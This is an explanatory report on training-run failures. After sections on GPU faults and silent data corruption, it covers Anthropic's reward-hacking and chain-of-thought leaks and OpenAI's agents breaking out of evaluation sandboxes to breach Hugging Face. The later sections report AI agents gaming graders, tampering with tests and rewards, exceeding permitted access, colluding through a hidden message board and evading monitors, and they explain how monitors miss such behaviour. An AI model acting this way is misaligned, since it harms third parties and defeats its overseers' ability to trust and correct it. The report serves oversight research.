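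*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026), a later paper from Meta, reports 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day for a job on about 32,000 GPUs. If each server holds eight GPUs, that is about nine interruptions a day. On the same assumption, the Llama 3 run had 3.8 per 1,000 servers per day, so the servers seem to have become more reliable. Automation again handled many of the failures, but engineers often had to investigate numerical faults by hand.

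The most detailed account of automatic diagnosis is *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which describes ByteRobust, a system that checks networks, GPUs and operating systems every few seconds. If a fault clearly belongs to one machine, ByteRobust removes that machine and restarts the job from a checkpoint. Otherwise it stops the job and runs tests. If the machines pass, it treats the fault as temporary and tries the job again. If the job still fails, it restores an earlier version of the training code.

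As a last resort, ByteRobust replays part of the job on small groups of machines. For example, in a set of 24 machines numbered 0 to 23, number 13 might be faulty. ByteRobust first forms six groups of consecutive numbers, and the group containing 12, 13, 14 and 15 fails. It then regroups the machines by the remainder when their number is divided by six, and the group containing 1, 7, 13 and 19 fails, so machine 13 is the only one in both failing groups.

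Across 19 large jobs, removing a machine after a live check resolved 33% of failures, retrying resolved 23%, restoring old code 9% and group replay 1%. ByteRobust's other automatic tools handled some of the remaining third. One of them compares what the processes in a stalled job are doing and removes the whole group of machines around any process that looks different. It may remove eight machines when only one or two are faulty. Wan and colleagues accept losing healthy machines because searching for the exact faulty ones would leave thousands of GPUs idle.

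ByteRobust kept a three-month job on 9,600 GPUs productive for up to 97% of the time. The remaining 3% is about 620,000 GPU-hours, more than Hugging Face used for all of SmolLM3's pretraining.

A count of incidents also doesn't show how much their recovery times differ. ByteRobust took 93 seconds on average to recover from a common type of GPU error, but 71 minutes when the loss became "not a number", the value a computer returns for an undefined result. Bad data, a code bug or a faulty GPU can all produce that symptom.

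Not every team has such software. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) says that the developers of Salamandra, a family of open models, had to resubmit the job by hand after every error. Other systems automate the diagnosis and leave the repair to people. *L4* (2025) searches the training logs for the faulty hardware, and engineers then isolate it and record the pattern for next time.

### Machines that return wrong numbers

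A damaged GPU can also keep running and return a wrong answer without signaling an error, which engineers call silent data corruption. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) found in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* that it may look like harmless numerical noise or cause loss spikes and stalled learning. They suggest recomputing the latest step when an update looks suspicious. Wrong numbers can also appear after training, when a company runs the finished model for users, as happened with Claude in 2025.

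Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, used AEGIS, a system that checks calculations during training at ByteDance, to measure how common the problem is. One of its checks adds up each row of a matrix product *AB* and compares the sums with *A* multiplied by the row sums of *B*, which should give the same result. If *A* is (1, 2) and the rows of *B* are (3, 4) and (5, 6), the product is (13, 16), which adds up to 29. The row sums of *B* are 7 and 11, and 1×7 + 2×11 is also 29. A GPU that returned 17 instead of 16 would fail the check. Rounding can also cause small mismatches, so AEGIS repeats suspicious calculations while a GPU is idle before it reports a fault.

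In 35 million GPU-hours, AEGIS found 18 incidents on 13 faulty GPUs and slowed training by 0.86%. Only three of the incidents caused a visible failure. At the rate of all 18 incidents, a cluster of 10,000 GPUs would have an incident about every eight days, and a run the size of SmolLM3's would have about a one-in-seven chance of at least one. The true rate may be higher, since other checks found one more faulty GPU and nobody knows how many went undetected.

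Testing the hardware beforehand does not solve the problem. Wan and colleagues put the recall of a standard diagnostic tool from Nvidia, the GPU maker, at 70%. Lei and colleagues found that the vendor's tests caught only two of eight faulty machines, though earlier screening had already removed the easy cases. Faults also develop with age. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied 23 defective GPUs and found that only a quarter of the faults had appeared in tests before deployment, while 40% emerged about a year after deployment.

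When corruption does become visible, engineers usually suspect the software first. Zheng and colleagues report that engineers often lose days or weeks this way. In one case, engineers started ten runs from the same checkpoint. Six had loss spikes, at different steps, and four had none. A software bug would normally appear at the same step in every run, so the engineers took the servers offline and looked for a defective GPU.

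ByteDance has automated much of that search with a system called SDCHunter, which makes two halves of the cluster process identical data and looks for the stage at which their results diverge. Training can resume within an hour of isolating that stage, and the system confirms the defective GPU offline within another hour. It has handled 40 incidents so far. These results come from the company that built the tools. Some cases also remain unsettled. Over one month, six of the 21 lower-confidence warnings from AEGIS pointed to the same GPU, but offline tests found nothing wrong with it.

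## Flawed training tasks at Anthropic in 2026

A training run can go wrong if its tasks reward the wrong behaviour, even when every calculation is correct. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had this problem in 2026 during reinforcement learning (RL), a stage that follows pretraining. In RL, a model attempts tasks, software scores each attempt, and training makes the behaviour in high-scoring attempts more likely. Each task comes with its own instructions, files, tools and scoring code, which engineers collectively call an environment.

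### How a task can teach cheating

Suppose an environment asks the model to repair a program and gives one point if the program then passes a set of tests. In 100 attempts, the model repairs the program eight times, edits the test file so that it accepts anything twice, and fails 90 times. The scoring code gives a point to each of the ten attempts that pass, so training strengthens whatever the model did in them, including the editing. Editing the tests this way is an example of what researchers call reward hacking, which means getting a high score without accomplishing the intended task.

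If the program were impossible to repair, perhaps because a file was missing, the eight attempts that succeeded honestly would fail. Only the two edits would score, so the model could learn only to cheat. Without those edits, all 100 attempts would score zero and the model would learn nothing.

A simplified calculation shows how the habit spreads. Let *c* be the share of attempts that cheat, and suppose that cheating always earns the point while honest work earns it with probability *h*. The average score is *c* + (1 − *c*)*h*, so raising *c* raises the score at a rate of 1 − *h*. If one adjustable number in the model controls *c* along the usual S-shaped curve, each update pushes that number towards cheating with a strength proportional to

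*c*(1 − *c*)(1 − *h*)

| Share of attempts that cheat | Honest work succeeds 90% of the time | Honest work never succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.002 | 0.020 |
| 50% | 0.025 | 0.250 |

The push toward cheating is ten times as strong on the impossible task. It is also about 13 times as strong when half the attempts involve cheating as when 2% do, so cheating spreads slowly at first and then quickly. If a check comes a few days late, cheating may already be a habit.

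In a real model, each update changes billions of numbers that affect all its behaviour, so behaviour learned in one environment can appear in others. The average score keeps rising, as it would if the model were getting better at the work. An engineer who watches only the score gets no more warning of the problem than Hugging Face got from SmolLM3's falling loss.

### The February rollback

In February 2026 Anthropic was training Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model at the time. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, reports that the company noticed the model writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments and replies. The instructions in some environments mentioned a reviewer, but the model also wrote these notes in tasks that never mentioned one. It had also learned to game a reward meant to encourage honesty by piling on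 disclaimers and caveats.

Anthropic discarded three days of training and resumed from a checkpoint that predated these habits. It also changed the environments, because the model could otherwise have learned the same habits again. Hugging Face had no earlier checkpoint without the fault when training SmolLM3, because the fault was present from the first step.

The notes to a reviewer were harmless in themselves but worrying because they suggested that the model was adapting its work to whoever awarded the score. OpenAI calls a model "reward-seeking" if it forms a representation of its grader and bases its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards. Partly trained versions of several companies' models have reasoned explicitly about what their graders would reward, without special prompting.

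The rollback did not end reward hacking. In April, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) described the direct effects of reward hacking on Mythos Preview as mitigated but not eliminated. When staff began using the model, it sometimes gave itself extra access or took destructive shortcuts to finish a task. Anthropic had seen loosely similar behaviour in training but had not known how it would carry over to real use. The company added environments that penalise such actions. These environments give no points for completing the task, because doing so could teach the model to take the same shortcuts more covertly.

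### More flags than people could judge

With Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic began building tools to monitor what its models learn in RL. It had detected that model's tendency to reward hack only late in training. At first it had a handful of classifiers, programs that sort text into categories such as "cheating" and "not cheating". By 2026 it automatically reviewed all environments before and during training runs. The review before training looks for tasks open to cheating and instructions that do not match the scoring. During training, monitors examine the model's attempts (episodes).

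Anthropic tested the recall of this monitoring by running one of its key components on a set of realistic reward hacks. The component detected about 90% of them often enough that they would have counted as severe issues in training. It did not reliably detect some attempts in which the model completed only the part of a task that would be graded, or one in which the model stated a wrong answer so confidently that the grading model accepted it. It also passed one hack because the instructions had permitted the behaviour. Trainers sometimes give such permission on purpose, a method called inoculation prompting, because a model that is allowed to take a shortcut is less likely to learn from it to misbehave elsewhere.

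Anthropic then had Mythos Preview rewrite transcripts of hacks that the monitor had reliably caught, to make the hacks harder to detect. After a single rewrite, none of the transcripts fell below the threshold for a severe issue. When the model could make up to 50 edits and see the monitor's reasoning, it got about 40% of them below the threshold. Anthropic considers this second test unrealistically hard for the monitor because the company does not train its models against it.

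If Anthropic took away the points whenever the monitor flagged an attempt, the monitor would soon become less useful. With 90% recall, it would miss ten of every 100 cheating attempts, and those ten would keep their points. Training would reinforce those attempts, and the model would learn to cheat in ways the monitor misses. Anthropic instead uses the flags to find and repair the faulty environment.

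A person has to judge each flagged environment, and by spring 2026 people could not keep up. Anthropic said it was producing environments faster than its systems could vet them, and that reward hacks and misconfigurations were outpacing its ability to filter or fix them. Anthropic gives no counts, but such a backlog grows quickly. For example, if a company adds 1,000 environments a month, its monitors flag 150 and its reviewers can judge 100, then 300 flagged environments are waiting after six months. The company must either train on environments nobody has cleared or hold them back and train on fewer.

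The 90% recall figure measures how well one component detected known kinds of cheating in transcripts, so it also gives little indication of how many flawed environments got through. Anthropic had not measured how well the review done before training worked, and it knew that this review had missed some problematic environments, which were caught only after the model had trained on them.

### The April freeze

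In April Anthropic froze all changes to its production RL environments for about a month. It had also found that a fraction of its runs had accidentally trained on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before it answers or acts. While tracing that fault, the company found other problems caused by messy code that had built up.

The teams in charge of environment quality and monitoring rebuilt the underlying software, and rewards and environments must now conform to an agreed specification. Anthropic asked environment owners to test and fix the environments they had built. It also overhauled the way it reviews environments, and a repaired one could not return to training until it had passed a new certification. A separate review helps because someone who left a loophole in a task may miss it again on a second reading.

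During the freeze, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the environments in its production mix and reinstated them only once they were fixed. The figure does not measure the share of training that taught cheating, because the problems also included broken tasks and misconfiguration, and because rarely used environments count as much as heavily used ones. These environments were in the production mix even though an automated review of all environments already existed.

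Anthropic found that human reviewers had in some cases dismissed environments that monitors had correctly flagged, which kept flawed tasks in training longer than necessary. Such mistakes lower the recall of the whole process. If a monitor catches 90% of flawed environments and reviewers wrongly dismiss one in five of those flags, the company fixes only 72% of the flawed environments.

About one environment in ten had a problem, so real faults were not rare, and alert fatigue probably does not explain these dismissals. Anthropic says it is tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag and expects to work more closely with environment owners to make the flags more precise. Tighter criteria may slow each decision, which would be a problem if environments keep arriving at the same pace.

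### The pause after the July incidents

On 30 July Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity evaluations. The models were told that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in an outside partner's environment gave them access. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during one of the institute's tests.

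Anthropic then paused higher-risk RL environments for its unreleased models for several weeks. For its evaluations, it had built a classifier that detects attempts to probe or escape a test environment, blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. It modified the classifier for training to avoid giving the model an incentive to evade it. By 31 August, most RL had resumed. Some high-risk environments were still paused awaiting manual review, and others needed an updated classifier.

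In a September follow-up, Anthropic described its search for further incidents. It had first searched about 141,000 transcripts but missed some in which the model had internet access, and in August it found a fourth incident among the missed transcripts. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, including many from RL. The first stage looked for signs of internet access and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, which Claude then reviewed. The scan found the four known incidents and no others of similar severity. Because people could not read that many flagged transcripts, this result depends on how well one Claude model recognises misconduct by another.

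The follow-up also found a gap in testing similar to the problem in training. Anthropic had never tested its models on a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no intended solution within its permitted scope. The company now asks its evaluation partners to confirm beforehand that each challenge is solvable, because models often look for other ways to complete a task when the intended way is unavailable.

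### A model trained on 80 flawed environments

Anthropic suspected that flawed training environments had contributed to the July incidents. To study the effects of such environments, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) deliberately trained a model on them in *Training a misaligned reward seeker*. They used large-scale reinforcement learning on 80 real production environments to train a model of the same class as Claude Opus, one of Anthropic's larger models. In some environments, monitoring had caught a model cheating during at least one real run, and quality reviewers had found the others hackable. The researchers called the resulting model Hacker-Opus and considered it a plausible stand-in for what Anthropic might have produced without its work on reward hacking.

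Researchers tested Hacker-Opus in simulations based partly on recent incidents at several organisations. Another language model generated the result of every command, so the tests put no real system at risk. In a scenario based on the UK institute's report, Hacker-Opus had permission to attack only the targets in the exercise, but it attacked another organisation's infrastructure even after describing that infrastructure as real. In a scenario based on an incident at OpenAI, it stole credentials, moved through the computing cluster and tried to take over the grader. In other tests, it tampered with its own reward function, gave advice on building biological weapons because it was trying to satisfy a grader, and repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring so it could cheat.

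The researchers ran the same cybersecurity simulations on the model as it was before this training, and it never carried out an unauthorised attack. Several publicly available Claude models did not misbehave to the same degree.

The comparison with the starting checkpoint is good evidence that training on the 80 environments caused the change, since the two versions differ only in that training. But it does not separate the effect of cheating from the effect of more RL in general. To do that, researchers would need to give the same checkpoint an equal amount of training on repaired versions of the tasks. The released models are a partial control because they had also been through a great deal of RL, but they differ from Hacker-Opus in other ways.

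The experiment also used a much higher proportion of flawed tasks than ordinary training does. All 80 environments were hackable, whereas Anthropic flagged a little over a tenth of its production mix. Testing only at 100% doesn't establish whether the effect at 10% would be a tenth as large or almost zero. Qi and colleagues conclude tentatively that reward hacking is "a plausible risk factor" behind the recent incidents, and Anthropic doesn't regard it as the only cause.

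Other evidence is mixed on whether learning to cheat leads to severe misalignment, meaning behaviour that conflicts seriously with what a model's developers intended. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes a model that learned to cheat without becoming severely misaligned. The article also summarises a 2025 Anthropic study that found sabotage and cooperation with malicious users after reward hacking, but that study added synthetic documents to the training.

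When Anthropic investigated the July incidents, it did not find a single root cause either. One fault it studied was biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies continuing. Mythos 5, for example, kept concluding that the real internet was a simulation. Anthropic found biased reasoning in RL transcripts, but it did not become more common as training went on, which suggests that the environments were not directly rewarding it. Hacker-Opus's behavior was closer to recklessness, which Anthropic identified as a separate fault.

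Qi and colleagues found it very hard to tell from normal behavioural evaluations that Hacker-Opus was misaligned. The model misbehaved when there was a clear grader to satisfy and a high reward for doing so, but otherwise it appeared aligned. It would therefore do well in an audit made up mostly of ordinary conversations. The researchers found no evidence of self-preservation or sabotaged research, two things that auditors might look for. They suggest that auditors will need new techniques, such as examining a model's internal workings.

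The audits of real models had a similar weakness. Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release auditing had not revealed misalignment as severe as that in the July incidents. It has since added tests for these particular behaviours, which should catch a repeat but depend on the company having already seen the failure.

### Reasoning text that reached the reward

The fault that Anthropic found before the April freeze was a technical error that let the scoring code in a number of environments see the model's chain of thought. The *Alignment Risk Update* reported that this affected about 8% of RL episodes for Mythos Preview. The affected episodes came from three areas of training: operating a computer through its graphical interface, office tasks, and a small set of science and engineering environments.

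The same error had affected two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and had gone unnoticed throughout their training. It was a silent fault, like the seed bug in SmolLM3.

If two attempts cheat in the same way but only one mentions the plan in its reasoning text, a grader that sees the text and marks that attempt down will give the other a higher score. Training then makes the model less likely to mention cheating, but no less likely to cheat. This would undermine monitoring that relies on chains of thought to find out what a model intends.

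Exposing the reasoning to a scorer creates this pressure only if the reasoning can affect the score. Code that checks only whether a spreadsheet contains the right total gives the same score whatever the reasoning was. The risk is greater when the scorer is a model that judges the whole attempt, and Anthropic confirmed that such models received the reasoning in some cases.

Anthropic does not know whether the exposure significantly changed Mythos Preview's reasoning. In one test, a model must complete a secret side task without a monitor noticing. When writing a long chain of thought, earlier models succeeded about 0% of the time and Mythos Preview about 3.8%. Anthropic called this a modest but notable change in the model's ability to control its reasoning text. The exposure may have contributed, but so may Mythos Preview's much greater general capability. In another test, researchers replaced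 the model's reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase, and its performance did not suffer. This suggests that the wording did not contain a hidden code, at least in mathematics, but a model could still omit parts of its reasoning from the text.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, considered the error a sign of a wider problem. In *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Redwood notes that Anthropic had already disclosed a separate technical error that exposed chains of thought ("CoT") during the training of Opus 4.6. That error affected fewer than 0.01% of samples, mostly near the end of training. Claude Opus 4's reasoning had also been exposed, apparently because Anthropic had not made clear whether staff should avoid doing so. Redwood argues that the earlier technical error should have led Anthropic to change its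 development process.

Redwood also estimates that someone who inspected 100 random examples of what the scoring code received would probably have found the larger fault, provided they knew that chains of thought should not be there. If 8% of examples contain the fault, the chance that 100 random ones all miss it is 0.92 to the power of 100, or about 1 in 4,000. The smaller fault occurs at a rate of 0.01%, so a sample of 100 has only about a 1% chance of including it, and an inspector would need about 30,000 examples to have a 95% chance.

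An automatic test is more practical for faults that rare. Redwood suggests changing only the reasoning text in a sample of attempts and checking whether the score changes. It thinks that noticing the larger fault in the earlier models would have taken a few person-hours, and that a process to catch most such environments before training would have taken a couple of person-weeks. These are an outsider's guesses. Redwood, which describes its account of what happened inside Anthropic as speculation, suspects that many groups were building environments in parallel and that nobody was directly responsible for ensuring they all kept the reasoning private.

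Anthropic's explanation fits that guess. It traced the leak to several misconfigurations in the software that runs its environments, and its new specification comes with technical measures to reduce the risk of a repeat. With a central rule, each group no longer has to remember the requirement on its own. Redwood had asked for more than a fix for this one fault, though. Its larger concern is that development will become harder to supervise as companies hand more of it to AI systems, which may not look for such errors themselves.

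Despite its criticism, Redwood praised Anthropic for disclosing these incidents. Because Anthropic's risk assessment did not rely much on readable chains of thought, Redwood did not treat the incidents as typical of the company's safety work. One Redwood researcher guessed that the accidents were not the main reason Claude models reveal less of their reasoning than OpenAI's do.

More disclosures followed in August. *Anthropic Risk Report*, a summary by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz of Anthropic's next risk report, has headings on further exposure of chains of thought to grading, direct training on misaligned behaviour during a production run, and a case of unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources.

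### METR's review in October

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that misalignment in the company's models is unlikely to cause catastrophic harm. Its reasons include that the models are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly, that severe misalignment across many situations would probably have been noticed, and that monitoring and other safeguards would probably limit the harm. The security blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low".

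METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, published its assessment of that argument on 20 October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. If they are right, the risk could stop being low as the models improve, even if the safeguards don't get worse.

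The reviewers also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They based this on examples in the internal version of the report that Anthropic left out of the public one. Outside readers therefore cannot examine the evidence for this criticism, which is one of the review's most important.

Jurkovic and colleagues relied solely on the internal report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to redact any part of the review or veto its publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR says it made minor changes in response to the company's feedback but did not change any conclusions. The publication of the criticism is some evidence that Anthropic used these rights sparingly, but readers would never have seen a review that the company had blocked.

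In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, published a month earlier, Cotra (2026) objected to relying on private judgements of this kind. Companies do not make standardised safety claims that outsiders could cleanly verify, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control. Cotra argues that the field can't develop safety standards if it has to depend on opaque judgement.

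METR's separate investigation of the incidents in Anthropic's cybersecurity evaluations has broader terms. METR has access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks, and the two organisations can extend it.

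## Warnings that did not stop the runs: OpenAI, May to July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their isolated environments and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the company that built SmolLM3. An agent is a model that works through a task by running commands and using tools. OpenAI staff had noticed warning signs in late May and again in June, but the work continued. A few people at OpenAI identified what the agents were doing, but they neither stopped the runs nor told the leaders who later had to decide about them. At Anthropic, by contrast, people had more flagged environments than they could judge.

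The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 cybersecurity tasks that tests whether a model can find and use weaknesses in software. OpenAI ran them in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers, and switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The agents could still reach an internal server that supplied software packages, and they began leaving notes for each other on it. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and a smaller part came from GPT-5.6 Sol, which the company has since released.

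### Who knew what, and when

OpenAI published two accounts on 26 August, a summary called *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the longer *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. Together they give the following sequence, with times in UTC.

| Date | Event | What people at OpenAI knew |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents exchange notes on the server and reach the internet without permission | An internal team sees an agent using the message board and some of the internet access |
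| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert | Responders trace it to an ExploitGym run and find the message board; on-call staff advise that the run need not stop |
| 4–5 July | Heavy agent activity crashes the server; OpenAI opens a security incident the next day | The leaders of the response know that agents compromised the server, but not about the message board |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity evaluations resume | The leaders still do not know about the board |
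| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems | Nobody has noticed |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announces an intrusion | OpenAI asks, as a customer, whether its own data is affected |
| 19 July | A security tool raises an alert at 12:03 | Responders begin stopping the runs at 17:37 |
| 20 July | OpenAI and Hugging Face compare evidence | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role | |

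The break-in began two weeks after responders found the message board. On 19 July, more than five and a half hours passed between the alert and the first attempt to stop the runs. During that time, agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters and read 956 stored secrets. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* also reports that figure.

The July alert concerned OpenAI's own network, not Hugging Face. Responders connected it to the Hugging Face intrusion because the agents' files contained Hugging Face credentials, two of which Hugging Face had already replaced after that intrusion. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, suggests that OpenAI might never have noticed if the agents had attacked only Hugging Face. That may go too far, since Hugging Face's investigators had also found the address of OpenAI's server, but OpenAI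 would then have had to learn from Hugging Face what its agents had done.

### Why the July response missed the earlier observations

The leaders who handled the July outage were dealing with a crashed server. Their investigators found an unauthorised user and settings that had been changed, as they might after an ordinary break-in. OpenAI took the server offline, cancelled the agents' credentials, blocked the weaknesses it had found and started a rebuilt server.

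According to OpenAI, these leaders did not know that the message board existed or why communication between the agents mattered. OpenAI has not explained why the team that saw the board in May, or the responders who found it in June, did not convey this. Its plan for changes suggests that this was partly because the agents' behaviour did not fit the usual categories of safety or security incident. Researchers may not see a stray note on a server as a security breach, and security staff may not consider that a crashed server could be a sign of what a model has learned.

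With that information, the leaders would have had a strong reason to delay the restart. The research model had been in training while the first message board existed, and OpenAI later found that serious unauthorised communication had risen sharply during one of the training runs that produced the model. A model with that habit is likely to look for another route when one weakness is closed. The rebuilt server came online early on 6 July. By the first minutes of 8 July, agents had reached the internet again, and that afternoon they had a new message board.

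On 27 June, however, the responders had found both the message board and the evaluation run behind it, and the on-call staff still advised against stopping, so a lack of information does not explain the decision. OpenAI does not give their reasons. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, the May team had epistemic access and the July leaders had causal power. The response staff on 27 June apparently had the knowledge and at least some influence over the run, but no clear rule that such behaviour was a reason to stop.

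Some executives may also have had a more general warning. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) quotes a *New York Times* report that two employees had emailed top executives months earlier, worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives replied that testing had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time. The newspaper saw the messages, but the claim that OpenAI added no security measures afterwards comes from the employees. The emails concerned monitoring in general, so they do not show that executives knew about the message board. The executives' reply suggests that the gap in monitoring was partly a choice made under time pressure.

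### Tasks that no model had solved

ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had answered correctly before the incident. Those 198 are 22% of all the tasks but 93% of the ones that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as one of the other 700.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), carried out with a researcher from Redwood Research, also found that the agents that began looking for ways to cheat usually had an impossible task, meaning that the weakness they were supposed to exploit could not be exploited. ExploitGym's developers did not intend to include impossible tasks, but it is often hard to tell in advance whether a task is possible.

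OpenAI also let some agents reason far more than its public products allow, and agents with higher limits were more likely to join the message board. About 1,200 agents eventually joined, and about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Flawed tasks, which can teach a model to cheat during training, gave the agents a reason to cheat during testing.

The break-in did not raise the agents' scores. METR found that the agents had worked out within hours how to produce the expected answers, but they expected the scoring program to reject answers obtained in the wrong way. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI's version of the program did not check how answers were obtained.

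OpenAI could have counted the unsolved tasks from its earlier results before the July runs, but it did so only during the investigation. Some of the 198 unsolved tasks may be very hard rather than broken, and a test needs some unsolved tasks to measure progress, so deleting them all would not have made sense. OpenAI could still have limited how long agents worked on them or watched those runs more closely. It now plans to use more training tasks that reward a model for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely.

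### How a monitor reads a model's reasoning

A chain-of-thought monitor is a second language model that reads what an agent writes as it works. Engineers give it a description of the misbehaviour to look for, followed by the agent's reasoning, commands and final output. It returns a judgement, which other software can turn into an alert.

In March 2025, OpenAI researchers Baker, Huizinga and colleagues tested the method in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, using GPT-4o to monitor a more capable model that was learning to write software. In one case, the agent noted that the tests checked only a certain function and that a real solution would be hard. It then wrote that it could "fudge" the result and made the function always report success. Someone who saw only the code might have taken it for unfinished work, but the agent had stated its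 intention in its reasoning.

The researchers compared this monitor with an otherwise identical one that saw only the agent's actions and outputs. They measured both monitors on two tricks that had spread through almost all the training tasks. In one, the agent ended the program before all the tests had run, and in the other it caused the tests to be skipped.

| | Recall, early exit | Recall, skipped tests | Recall, both | Precision |
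|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions and outputs only | 40% | 80% | 60% | 81% |
| Reasoning as well | 93% | 97% | 95% | 77% |

The monitor that read the reasoning caught far more of the cheating. Its precision was slightly lower, but this is hard to interpret because Baker and colleagues checked the flags with a simple text search for the two tricks, so a flag for any other real trick counted as a mistake.

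Like Anthropic's 90%, the 95% applies only to kinds of cheating that the researchers already knew about. ExploitGym is also harder to monitor because the assigned task is to attack software. Reasoning about a break-in may be legitimate there, so the monitor needs information about which systems the agent is allowed to attack.

Baker and colleagues also tried including the monitor's verdict in the training reward. A little of this training improved the agent's performance without increasing its cheating, but with too much, the agent kept cheating and stopped writing about its intention to cheat. The researchers warned that even repairing the tasks a monitor flags, as Anthropic does, might gradually favour the tricks the monitor misses, though they had found no evidence of this.

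### The runs that nobody was monitoring

By 2026 OpenAI was using chain-of-thought monitors on many of its largest reinforcement learning runs and on most of its staff's use of coding agents, but not on the evaluations that led to the break-in. In August the company told reporters that it had closely monitored only the "highest risk workloads" (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, described paying close attention to agents' logs as "101 of agent monitoring".

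A monitor with good recall still misses faults in runs it doesn't cover. Suppose a company monitors 95% of its 1,000 runs, with 95% recall. If all ten runs with serious misbehaviour are among the 50 unmonitored ones, the company detects none of them. Coverage therefore has to be highest for the riskiest runs. The July evaluations were clearly risky, since they involved very capable models attempting cyberattacks with reduced safeguards.

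OpenAI had removed safeguards from these tests because a program that blocks dangerous actions would hide what a model can do. That reason does not apply to a monitor that only reads the transcript and alerts a person, because the monitor does not affect the agent's work unless someone stops the run. If someone does, the company loses part of a measurement.

The agents began writing notes to each other during training in May, when OpenAI was already monitoring many training runs. The company has not said whether it was monitoring those runs. If it was, the monitors either missed the behaviour or raised flags that did not lead to action. Otherwise, the gap in monitoring extended beyond the July evaluations.

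### Would the current monitor have given a day's warning?

OpenAI says its current monitoring system would have caught the first relevant activity and paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The timing is plausible. The agents had their new message board at about 16:00 on 8 July, and the first confirmed disclosure of data from Hugging Face's systems came about 60 hours later, at 04:38 on 11 July. Even a monitor that took a day and a half to detect the activity would have given a day's warning. The agents also wrote openly about what they were doing, and some wrote that the attack was outside their task.

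But OpenAI used what it learned from the investigation to improve the monitor's recall for these kinds of behaviour, so testing the improved version on the same incident is a poor measure of how well it would detect new ones. A fairer test would use the monitor as it stood on 7 July, or run the current one on another organisation's incident that its developers had not studied.

OpenAI also gives no false positive rate for the system. METR reports that the July experiments launched tens of thousands of agents, and that just over 50 had joined the message board within a few hours of its first message. With real cases that rare, even a 1% false positive rate could have produced several false flags for every true one. OpenAI pages people only for severe alerts, but whether a page on 8 July would have stood out among false alarms still depends on the actual rate.

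Even a perfectly timed alert might not have stopped the runs. The 27 June alert came 14 days before the break-in, and responders interpreted it correctly. Another day of warning would have helped only if people had acted on it, so the monitor's value depends on OpenAI's new rules for responding to alerts.

METR's investigation does not settle the matter. It mostly covered 7 to 13 July and excluded the earlier training incidents, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned changes. The investigators had not seen OpenAI's report before it was published and did not set out to confirm its claims. OpenAI says outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, helped validate its key findings, but it does not say whether the monitoring claim was one of them.

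### New rules for stopping and restarting

OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. For models in the more powerful Astra class, it requires monitoring of all tool use. Forlini reports that the new security controls increase the computing needed for parts of training by an average of 20%.

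The company is also writing rules that sort incidents by severity and set out which teams must respond and which behaviours staff must escalate, including attempts to get around boundaries and unauthorised coordination between agents. Under such rules, the team that saw the message board in May would have had to report it, even if its members thought it unimportant.

When a monitor flags worrying behaviour, the system is meant to notify staff within 30 minutes. The most severe alerts page responders at any hour, and the responders may end the experiment themselves. If they cannot confirm within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. OpenAI is also working on software that would end an evaluation if nobody answers the page.

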